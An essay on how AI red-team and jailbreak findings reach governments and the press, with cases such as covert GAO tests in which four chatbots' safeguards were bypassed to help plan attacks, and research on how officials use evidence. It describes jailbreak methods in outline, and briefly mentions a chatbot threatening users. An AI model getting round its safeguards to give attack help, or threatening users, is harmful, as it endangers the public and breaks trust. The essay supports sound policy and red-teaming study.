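# How AI Red-Team Results Reach Policymakers and Journalists, and What Makes Them Change Decisions

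## What a red-team result is and how it reaches a decision

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm, usually so that someone can fix the weakness before a hostile user finds it. Developers do it to their own models, and so do government institutes, outside companies and academics. Governments have acted on some findings and left others unpublished, and the number of flaws found does not explain the difference. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models three days after their release. Anthropic understood the reason to be that officials had learned of a way around one model's protections, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In October 2024 about 40 researchers at an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found 139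 such ways in several AI systems, but NIST never published the report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* and a participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025).

### The basic terms

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that takes orders and must never reveal the bakery's rye bread recipe. An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as sending the chatbot 200 sample orders and counting its mistakes. *Red-teaming* is an evaluation in which the tester plays an opponent, for example by spending an afternoon trying to get the chatbot to reveal the recipe. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, contrasts red-teaming with benchmark tests, which put the same prompts to every model. Red-teamers change their prompts as they learn what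 works, which helps them find flaws but makes their results hard to compare.

A *safeguard* is a measure to stop misuse. The bakery might train the chatbot to refuse recipe questions, filter out any reply that contains the quantities of flour and water, and suspend customers who keep asking. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for the recipe in the form of a nursery rhyme. If the same trick also works for supplier prices, the staff rota and nearly everything else the bakery wants to keep private, it is a *universal* jailbreak.

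A jailbreak that gets the bakery's recipe out of a chatbot may not help anybody. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to a bad actor. *Uplift* measures the second: how much better people do a harmful task with the AI system than with other available means. The *baseline* is what a result is compared against, in this case those other means. In a harmless version of the test, one group of home bakers uses the chatbot, another uses cookbooks and a search engine, and judges score the loaves. The gap in scores is the uplift, and the second group supplies the baseline. If a newspaper printed the bakery's recipe last year, the jailbreak still works, but the uplift is close to zero.

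Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks can score the same model behaviour differently depending on what other tools can do. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would rate as a serious problem. A model that finds it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. The scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives low scores to anything rival models can also do, and it concedes that developers and governments have no agreed standard of severity.

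### One version, one set of safeguards, one set of instructions

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates at the request of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. By the time the report became public on 18 November, the companies had newer models. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and got more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. OpenAI ran that check itself, so it is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, but it does show how quickly a finding can become outdated. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO also agreed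 with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among platforms.

The same version of a model can also behave differently depending on its *system prompt*, the text that operators usually give it before the user types anything. In an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Zach Whitman of the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, described testing models without a system prompt, then with one, then with a deliberately negative one. The language of the request matters too. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests to a small open model in English and got no unsafe answers. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Software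 translated the requests and labelled the answers, and the rates for individual languages are unreliable, but an English-only test would have found no unsafe answers from this model.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much the instructions given to testers matter. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, including length and how precisely they name the harm. They then took five real instruction texts from organizations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier models). A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions.

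An AI attacker produced 100 attack prompts from each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave valid data. Another model graded every response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack. The attacker, its method of refining prompts and the grading model stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
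|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

More specific instructions raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it in the other domains. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions did best, at 22.7%. For physical harm, success fell from 14.6% with the vaguest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific, and the researchers saw the most heavily guarded target model refuse requests because they named a particular poison. The kind of harm tested mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical switch between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a switch between models.

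These effects are modest, with the four features in the table accounting for about 6% of the variance in outcomes. No human testers took part, but the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a frontier model. The results for examples and definitions are less certain because those features depended on which of the five source texts was used, and the texts differ in other ways. The results for the kind of harm and the level of detail are firmer because the researchers assigned those features. These firmer results are enough to support the study's practical point, that a report of few harms in some area partly reflects what the testers were looking for.

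### Before and after safeguards

*Pre-mitigation* testing examines a model without its safeguards, and *post-mitigation* testing examines it with them, as released. In the bakery example, pre-mitigation testing could correctly find that the chatbot knows the recipe, while post-mitigation testing correctly finds that customers can almost never get it. Government testers sometimes get both kinds of access. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI models stripped of guardrails, along with prototypes of its safeguards.

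Anthropic's two models of June 2026 show how far apart the answers can be. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic claims that it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and Anthropic claims that it gives attackers nothing unique. A reporter could therefore follow Anthropic's account faithfully and still describe the same underlying model as either an extraordinary hacking tool or no special threat.

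Pre-mitigation results matter most for judging what happens if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. Post-mitigation results, such as GAO's, show an official what users can get from the model today, but they include only what the testers managed to elicit.

### The route of a finding

Ofcom divides a red-team exercise into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, write the attacks and enter them, analyse the outputs, then act on the findings and "potentially" publish them. The route to a government decision starts in the last step, and few findings pass through everyone along it.

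The tester knows the most about a red-team result, including every failed attempt. The failed attempts and the tester's instructions tend to be the first details left out as the result is passed on. Feffer and colleagues found published reports that mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

The finding then goes to the developer, who often decides when the public hears of it and in what words. In 2025 the US government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI described the work that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) as an example of fruitful collaboration. When the developer writes the account, it can easily leave out the testers' own view of how serious the problem was. GAO skipped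 this step by testing without the developers' knowledge.

The finding then goes into a report or a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Authors remove details that would help a copycat, usually for good reason, so outsiders can't repeat the test. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that testers had publicly shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of six well-known exercises.

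Press offices want quotable lines, which can leave out how a result was produced. GAO's investigators assembled attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and GAO judged the results "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quoted Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, as saying that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". Her statement leaves out the investigators' share of the work. OpenAI had complained that the report itself similarly blurred the chatbots' contribution with the investigators'.

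Journalists have even less room to explain a test's limits, at least in headlines. The Hindustan Times headline *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* gives all four products the same failing grade, though GAO had run only one test on each. Other outlets, including MeriTalk, did report the limits.

Legislative staff condense the report and its coverage into memos and hearing questions, but they cannot add evidence the test did not collect. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Staff therefore cannot give a senator a figure for how much the chatbots added.

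The route ends with an official who has a *policy lever*, an existing power they could use to act on the finding, such as export control, procurement or a hearing. By then the evidence may be a spoken summary. Anthropic complained that the June order came with no specifics and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, though officials may have had more evidence than they shared.

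### Five levels of uptake

*Uptake* is what a finding leads to, and it has five levels.

1. **Press coverage:** news outlets reported in November 2026 that GAO had got four chatbots to help plan attacks.
2. **Official citation:** Hassan cited the GAO findings in a call for legislation.
3. **Formal inquiry:** a Senate committee holds a hearing on AI risks, as Hassan has promised for the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.
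4. **Government act:** the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
5. **Verified change in a product or practice:** Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported jailbreak, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after.

A finding can reach the fifth level without passing through the first if a developer quietly repairs a flaw and an outsider confirms the repair. Outside confirmation is hard to get. Anthropic says the new classifier is over 99% effective against the reported technique, and CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards also comes from Anthropic's account.

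### Sequence and cause

A decision that follows a finding was not necessarily caused by it. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, the GAO report "has compelled" Hassan to plan hearings. But Hassan had asked for the tests, and GAO began its audit in December 2025, almost a year before the report came out. Her concern about AI could explain both the report and the hearings.

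The June order also has a rival explanation. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that three months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The jailbreak may have prompted the order, or it may have given officials grounds for something they were already inclined to do, and the timing is consistent with both.

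In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the kind of testing described in the unpublished report on the NIST exercise. Red-teaming was already federal policy under the previous president, whose 2023 executive order on AI mentions it eight times, according to Feffer and colleagues. Someone who worked on the plan may have read the draft report, but the report isn't needed to explain why the plan called for this testing.

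To show that a finding changed an official's decision, one has to know what the official would have done without it. A randomised experiment tests this directly by giving the finding to some officials and withholding it from others. The next best method is to use a comparison group, for instance by comparing companies named in an audit with similar companies that it left out. A single documented case can show that an official knew of the finding and cited it as a reason. That is useful evidence, though people do not always give their real reasons.

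Any collection of famous cases will tend to make red-team results look more powerful than they are. A finding that leads to an export order makes news around the world, while most shelved reports get little public attention. The fate of the NIST exercise became widely known only because people familiar with it talked to WIRED.

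## Theories of how governments use research

Decades before anyone red-teamed a chatbot, social scientists began studying why officials ignore research. They mostly studied social policy, farming and the environment, so applying their theories to AI testing is an extrapolation. Suppose a university team finds a jailbreak that makes a welfare agency's chatbot disclose claimants' records, and sends its report to the ministry in charge. Four well-known theories lead to different guesses about what the ministry will do next.

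### Caplan's two communities

In 1979 Nathan Caplan proposed that researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds with different values, rewards and languages. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, a later re-examination of his theory, explains that he was following C. P. Snow, who had described the humanities and the natural sciences as "two cultures". For example, a university team might report that its jailbreak of a chatbot worked in 31% of 400 attempts under one system prompt, while the official reading the report wants to know whether to switch the chatbot off.

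Caplan's theory predicts that officials won't use a red-team report unless someone who understands both testing and government explains it to them. It also predicts that officials will use results from testers they work with more often than equally strong results from strangers. The theory would be hard to defend if officials acted just as often on technical reports that came from strangers and that no one had explained to them, or if findings regularly went unused where testers and officials already worked together.

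The NIST exercise is one case of a finding being held up that way. A government agency ran it, and the reported obstacle to publication was political pressure, not poor communication. One case can't refute a claim about what usually happens, but this one suggests that the important gap can be between technical staff and political leaders within a government.

### Weiss's many meanings of use

Carol Weiss argued, also in 1979, that "using" research can mean several things. In *instrumental* use, a finding settles a decision. For example, a ministry reads a red-team report on a chatbot and takes the chatbot offline. In *conceptual* use, research changes how officials understand a problem without settling a specific decision. Two years later, the ministry might ask every supplier about jailbreaks under its purchasing rules, though nobody there remembers the report. In *political* use, officials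 who have already made up their minds cite the finding to support their position.

In an earlier article, from 1977, Weiss wrote that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, quotes the line and thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. If that holds for AI, most red-team results will not lead to a traceable decision, but a series of them will change the questions officials ask. This prediction would be less plausible if a large share of findings each changed an identifiable decision, or if officials still described AI risks in the same terms after years of jailbreak reports.

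The theory of political use predicts that the people who cite a finding will mostly be those who already held the view it supports. Officials reversing a stated position after reading a result would be evidence against it. Senator Hassan asked for the GAO tests and then cited them, which is consistent with political use, but also with her having suspected a problem and being willing to drop the matter if all four chatbots had refused.

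Weiss listed seven meanings of research use, and almost any response from a ministry fits one of them. Her scheme is therefore better for classifying uses than for predicting them. Its most testable part is the claim about which uses are common. The scheme also shows that a count based on the five levels of uptake will miss most conceptual use, because all five levels record visible events.

### Kingdon's three streams

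John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why the US government takes up some subjects and neglects others. Kingdon describes three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe need action, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may refine for years before any politician wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of staff, public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and someone who has been promoting a proposal can attach it to the problem.

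In Kingdon's theory, a red-team result enters policymaking through the problem stream. The theory predicts that even a strong result will not change policy without a ready proposal and a willing politician, and that a weaker one can lead to a new rule if both are in place. If a jailbreak report arrives when the ministry already has a draft rule on chatbot audits and a new minister wants an early success, the rule has a good chance. The same report would have been ignored two years earlier, before either was in place. Caplan's theory gives no reason to expect that difference, because the gap between researchers and policymakers is the same both times.

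A government act would count against Kingdon's theory if it followed a strong finding when nobody had a proposal ready and political leaders had shown no interest. The June 2026 order against Anthropic does not count against it, because officials used an existing power, export control, and the Pentagon was already in dispute with the company. But the theory passes this check too easily, since a historian can nearly always find an old proposal and an interested politician after the fact. A fair test would require recording which proposals were circulating, and who backed them, before each result came out. It would also need to include results that led to nothing even though both conditions were met.

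### Cash and colleagues on salience, credibility and legitimacy

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) argue that science is more likely to lead to action when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on crisis communication. Cash, Clark and four of the same colleagues define the terms in an earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002).

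*Salience* is relevance to the choices someone faces. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because the countries it was meant for had little interest in the questions it covered, and they largely ignored it. Timing also matters, and the working paper cites Kingdon for the point that information may have no effect if it comes too early or too late.

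*Credibility* is whether the audience believes the information meets scientific and technical standards. Officials often can't judge this themselves, so they rely on indirect signs, such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. *Legitimacy* is whether the audience considers the process fair and unbiased. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

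According to the working paper, each attribute has a threshold, and a shortfall in any one of them can make the whole effort fail. A technically excellent jailbreak report from a rival chatbot company should therefore have little influence if the ministry thinks the company rigged the comparison. Raising one attribute can also lower another. If the ministry chooses what the testers look for, the results will be more relevant, but critics can call them political. GAO's audit had a similar problem. A senator had requested it, which made it salient to at least one powerful reader, but the companies then attacked its methods.

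If officials acted on a result that they themselves considered irrelevant, weak or unfair, that would count against the theory. But the theory is hard to test because Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds exist but not where they lie, and add that they vary between issues and over time. Whenever a finding fails to influence a decision, someone can say that one attribute must have fallen below its threshold. Researchers could prevent this by asking officials to rate a finding before anyone knows whether it will influence a decision. Field experiments can test the theory more directly by varying one attribute while holding the others fixed.

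### How much evidence should AI policy wait for?

All four theories describe what officials do with evidence. Researchers also disagree about how much evidence officials should demand, and that dispute intensified in 2025. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objected to the earlier paper's view that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors set out a fuller position in the journal *Science*.

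The best argument on Bommasani's side is that a government can better decide where to intervene if it knows the *marginal risk*, the extra risk that AI brings. Marginal risk is the policy counterpart of uplift. Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, so stricter checks by suppliers could stop attackers whether or not they used AI. Restricting chatbots would stop only those who could not have succeeded without one. A government that acts before it understands the marginal risk may choose a measure that is useless or unnecessary.

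Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are hard to measure. Others have no precedent, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. A government that waits for strong evidence will tend to neglect the risks that companies hide or researchers find hard to study.

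Casper and colleagues' best argument depends on the difference between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, and *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. A ban on releasing any model that fails a jailbreak test would be a substantive rule. One of the 15 measures they recommend is a process rule requiring independent testers to assess each model and report their access, methods and findings. In February 2025 they judged that none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed fully required this, though China, the EU and South Korea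 partly did.

Casper and colleagues also note that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be a stalling tactic, but not that any particular demand is one. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp, but they did complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

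The *Science* article concedes much of this. It lists its authors' company ties, acknowledges the tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents, and calls on governments to help produce evidence while they wait for it. It recommends incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers who jailbreak models in good faith. To address the worry about endless delay, it proposes the *if-then protocol*, an advance agreement about which evidence will trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Such a protocol would also give red-teamers a proposal that is ready when the result arrives, which they usually lack, according to Kingdon's theory.

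The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. At least for process regulation, Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply to any model above a certain cost or amount of computing power, because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues want obligations in proportion to the burden on developers and warn against relying entirely on such thresholds. The two groups also give different weight to uncertainty when considering substantive rules.

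The two positions lead to nearly the same conclusion about the GAO audit. Under the marginal-risk standard, findings without a web-search baseline are a weak basis for restricting chatbots. Casper and colleagues' argument implies that the missing comparison is a reason to require more outside testing. Bommasani and his co-authors also want more outside testing, though they emphasize incentives and legal protection more.

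Both sides would still need someone governments trust to judge the results. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites both, proposes in its title that a leading machine-learning conference do part of that work. Casper and colleagues had used the same conference as an example of industry influence, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among its top 20 contributors of papers in 2023. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the conference might be highly credible but not legitimate enough.

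### Red-teaming as a show of security

*Security theater* is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety comes close to security theater. They allow that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, but they object to vague exercises that serve to calm regulators. In the six exercises they examined, testers more often had a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, than a specific one. Testers with little time kept returning to attacks that worked easily, so more complex risks may have gone untested. A company could then truthfully announce that a large team had attacked its model, even if nobody had tried the most important attack.

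Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that companies' safety claims became acceptable because of the visible routine of testing, not because of what the tests can prove. They reason that testing can't deliver the guarantees policymakers want, because the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 30 successive yes-or-no branches has more than a billion paths. Testers can try only a fraction of them, so any estimate of overall reliability depends on assumptions about the rest. The same is true of a language model, because users can type anything.

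This argument is strong against a company's claim that its model is safe because it was red-teamed. It has no force against a finding of failure, because one working jailbreak proves that a flaw exists. A test also doesn't have to guarantee safety to be more than theater. Crash tests can't guarantee that a car is safe, but they still lead to better cars. There is also little evidence that red-teaming reassures regulators. Feffer and colleagues analysed public comments sent to NIST, which show how organisations present red-teaming but not how officials react.

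Weiss's list includes a *tactical* use of research, in which an organisation deflects criticism by saying that a study is under way, whatever the study finds. Red-teaming for show fits that description. The way to detect it is to ask whether a different result would have changed anything, and Feffer and colleagues offer questions that help. Before the exercise, did anyone name the specific threat and the level of risk they would accept? Did the testers have resources like those of a real attacker? Afterwards, who saw the report, who was responsible for fixing the problems, and how did anyone check that the fixes worked?

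A company can also fill in a questionnaire for show, so what it changes in response to test results is better evidence than its answers. The most convincing evidence would be a developer stating in advance which result would delay a release, then delaying one when that result appears. Publication is less reliable evidence, because testers sometimes have good security reasons to withhold details and a well-publicised exercise can lead to no repairs. Anthropic's response to the June 2026 jailbreak, as the company describes it, shows several signs of being substantive, since it involved a specific flaw, a repair aimed at that flaw and a government retest.

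## Experiments in which officials received research findings

Several research teams have given officials study findings and recorded what the officials then believed or did. In the most informative experiments, the researchers chose at random which officials received the findings. The findings mostly concerned tax letters, schooling and other ordinary government business.

### A 45-minute briefing for Brazilian mayors

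Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, report the best evidence that hearing about a finding can change what a government does. In 2016 they randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília and invited them to a session on reminder letters for taxpayers. A local presenter showed the mayors a template letter, told them how much such letters had raised tax payments in earlier trials and gave them a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls to ask whether they sent reminders.

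About 32% of the towns whose mayors were not invited adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the adoption rate by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 and a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) from about zero to 21 points. This estimate applies only to the 38% of invited mayors who attended. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the invitation raised adoption by roughly four points.

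Because mayors were invited at random, the session probably caused the change, but the experiment can't show which part of it did. The mayors may have responded to the evidence, the template or the endorsement of the national association of municipalities, which organised the convention. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked as well. They have stronger evidence against the possibility that the session simply made mayors keener to collect taxes, because it had no detectable effect on another common policy, financial incentives for paying on time.

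Finance officials in the invited mayors' towns, who had not been invited themselves, also gave more accurate estimates later of how well reminder letters work, presumably because the mayors had told them about the finding or passed on the summary. A minister who hears about a jailbreak also depends on other people to act on it, so a summary to hand to the staff who run the chatbot could be useful, though the experiment did not test the summary separately.

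### How officials weigh a result

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, about half of them mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. Each official could then bid for the result of a randomly chosen study of such a programme. The researchers set the price at random, and it was usually zero, so most officials saw the result whatever they had bid. The officials then guessed again.

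The officials bid for research findings with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets for one finding, worth about $36 by the researchers' estimate, and 99% offered at least one ticket. They offered 3.8 more tickets on average (standard error 0.8) for a study with a large sample.

The researchers described the change in each official's guess with a weighted average:

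new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × study result

Officials gave the study an average weight, *w*, of about 0.32 (standard error 0.02). An official who expected a gain of 0.40 on the researchers' scale and then read of a gain of 0.10 would typically lower their estimate to about 0.30. Responses varied widely. About 28% of officials did not change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the result, although some of this is rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

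A larger study should get more weight because chance affects its result less. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) should grow in proportion to the number of participants. The officials took sample size into account but gave it too little importance. The Colombian study was 10.9 times the size of the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The larger American study was 37.9 times the size of the smaller one, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high.

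Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness in experiments with about 400 people, including policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, at events and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants were relatively insensitive to the width of confidence intervals. Suppose a red-team report shows that one jailbreak worked in 5 of 16 attempts and another in 124 of 400. Both succeeded 31% of the time, but the first jailbreak's true success rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 56%, while the second's is probably between about 27% and 36%. Both experiments suggest that officials would treat the two results as more alike than they are.

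The experiments differ on whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their estimates more when a programme had worked better than they expected than when it had worked worse. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues found almost no difference, with an extra weight on good news of 0.02 (standard error 0.07). That estimate is too imprecise to rule out good news counting about 50% more than bad news. The larger studies in the Brazilian experiment also reported smaller benefits, so officials who trusted large studies more would have seemed more receptive to bad news.

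Whichever result is right, officials' reactions to a jailbreak report may also depend on their stake in the chatbot. A ministry that has just bought the chatbot may discount the report, while one that wanted a reason to refuse it may welcome the report. Neither experiment tested officials with such a stake.

Officials can also underreact to the size of an effect. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* describes a 2021 survey experiment in which 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies assessed the value of hypothetical government programmes with different levels of impact. Toma and Bell's *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022) reports that these employees valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3.3% more, an elasticity of 0.33. Members of the public were less sensitive,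 with an elasticity of 0.21.

Toma and Bell then tested two aids, one that put programmes side by side and one that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. On average, the aids raised the employees' elasticity by 0.20, to about 0.53. Experience with evaluation did not predict greater sensitivity, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, so low sensitivity may not be confined to novices.

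A side-by-side format would suit red-team results well. An official who reads that 12% of attacks on one chatbot succeeded may not know whether that is a lot, but can easily compare it with a 3% success rate for the same attacks on a competing chatbot. A single figure for total impact would be much harder to produce, because someone would have to estimate the harm each successful attack could cause.

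### Why US cities dropped messages that worked

The Brazilian experiments suggest that lack of information can hold officials back. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied officials who already had the information. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. One trial compared a standard letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one. In 52 of the 73 trials, though, the city had sent no similar message before. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every city department involved whether it had used the tested message after the trial.

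Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

| Feature of the trial | Share adopted afterwards |
|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 17% in the lowest third, 28% in the middle, 38% in the highest |
| Statistical result | 25% negative or zero, 25% positive but not significant, 30% positive and significant |
| Original city staff | 19% if they had left, 33% if someone remained |
| Type of message | 12% if new, 67% if the city already sent a version of it |

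Only the last difference is statistically significant. It stayed at about 60 points (standard error 15) when the researchers compared trials within the same city and allowed for policy area, effect size and other features. Emails, which cost almost nothing to send, showed the same pattern as paper letters, so postage does not explain the difference. Where the message was new, cities that did not adopt it usually sent nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the main cause is organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it and can easily change the wording, but a city sending a new letter has to set up a routine for it.

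This study followed up past trials that had randomised which residents got which letter, but not which cities already had a letter. Departments that already had one may therefore differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Inertia is a credible explanation because the gap was large and remained in comparisons within cities, but these results do not prove it.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation. Fifteen of the city staff brought up the trial results years later, and 14 of them had the results right. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, the employees rated priority from decision-makers as a key factor and put stronger evidence near the bottom. Researchers and other forecasters had expected the size of the effect to matter much more than it did, and existing messages to matter much less. AI testers could easily make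 the same mistake and spend another month strengthening a result when the obstacle is that nobody at the ministry is responsible for acting on it.

The American and Brazilian results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The Brazilian study compared mayors who had heard about the research with mayors who had not. The American cities had all run the trials themselves, so they differed in what happened after they knew the result. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the briefing had a larger effect in towns that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though they note that another model could explain the pattern.

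The strength of the evidence may matter more for less direct uses of a finding. In 22% of the trials, the city reported using the idea elsewhere or running further trials of its own. Such uses were 26 percentage points more common after statistically significant results (standard error 11), holding other features constant, and existing messages did not make them more likely. Carol Weiss would probably have called much of this conceptual use. The numbers depend on what city staff happened to mention, and DellaVigna and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

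### Personal briefings in state legislatures

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators received research about pending bills. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had worked for a caucus in a southern state, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met with about 75 legislators. He concluded that lack of information limits the positions legislators take and that staff briefings can help. The experiment involved few legislators, all from one state, so it is limited evidence of what a national legislature would do.

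The briefings also influenced people who did not receive them. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports evidence from two field experiments that legislators copy their colleagues' positions. Comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators will therefore understate a briefing's effect if some of the unbriefed ones follow their briefed colleagues. This copying also gives testers a reason to start with the legislator whom others trust on technology, who may not be the one most eager to meet.

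The messenger also seems to matter. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This fits Cash and colleagues' claim that people use research more when they consider its source fair. But the experiments took place in different legislative sessions, so the messenger may not have been the only difference between them.

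*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion. The Brazilian officials seemed more interested in research, but they were bidding lottery tickets for findings on a programme they could run. A busy legislator has less reason to read an unsolicited report on a model that the state neither buys nor regulates.

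### Experiments about AI

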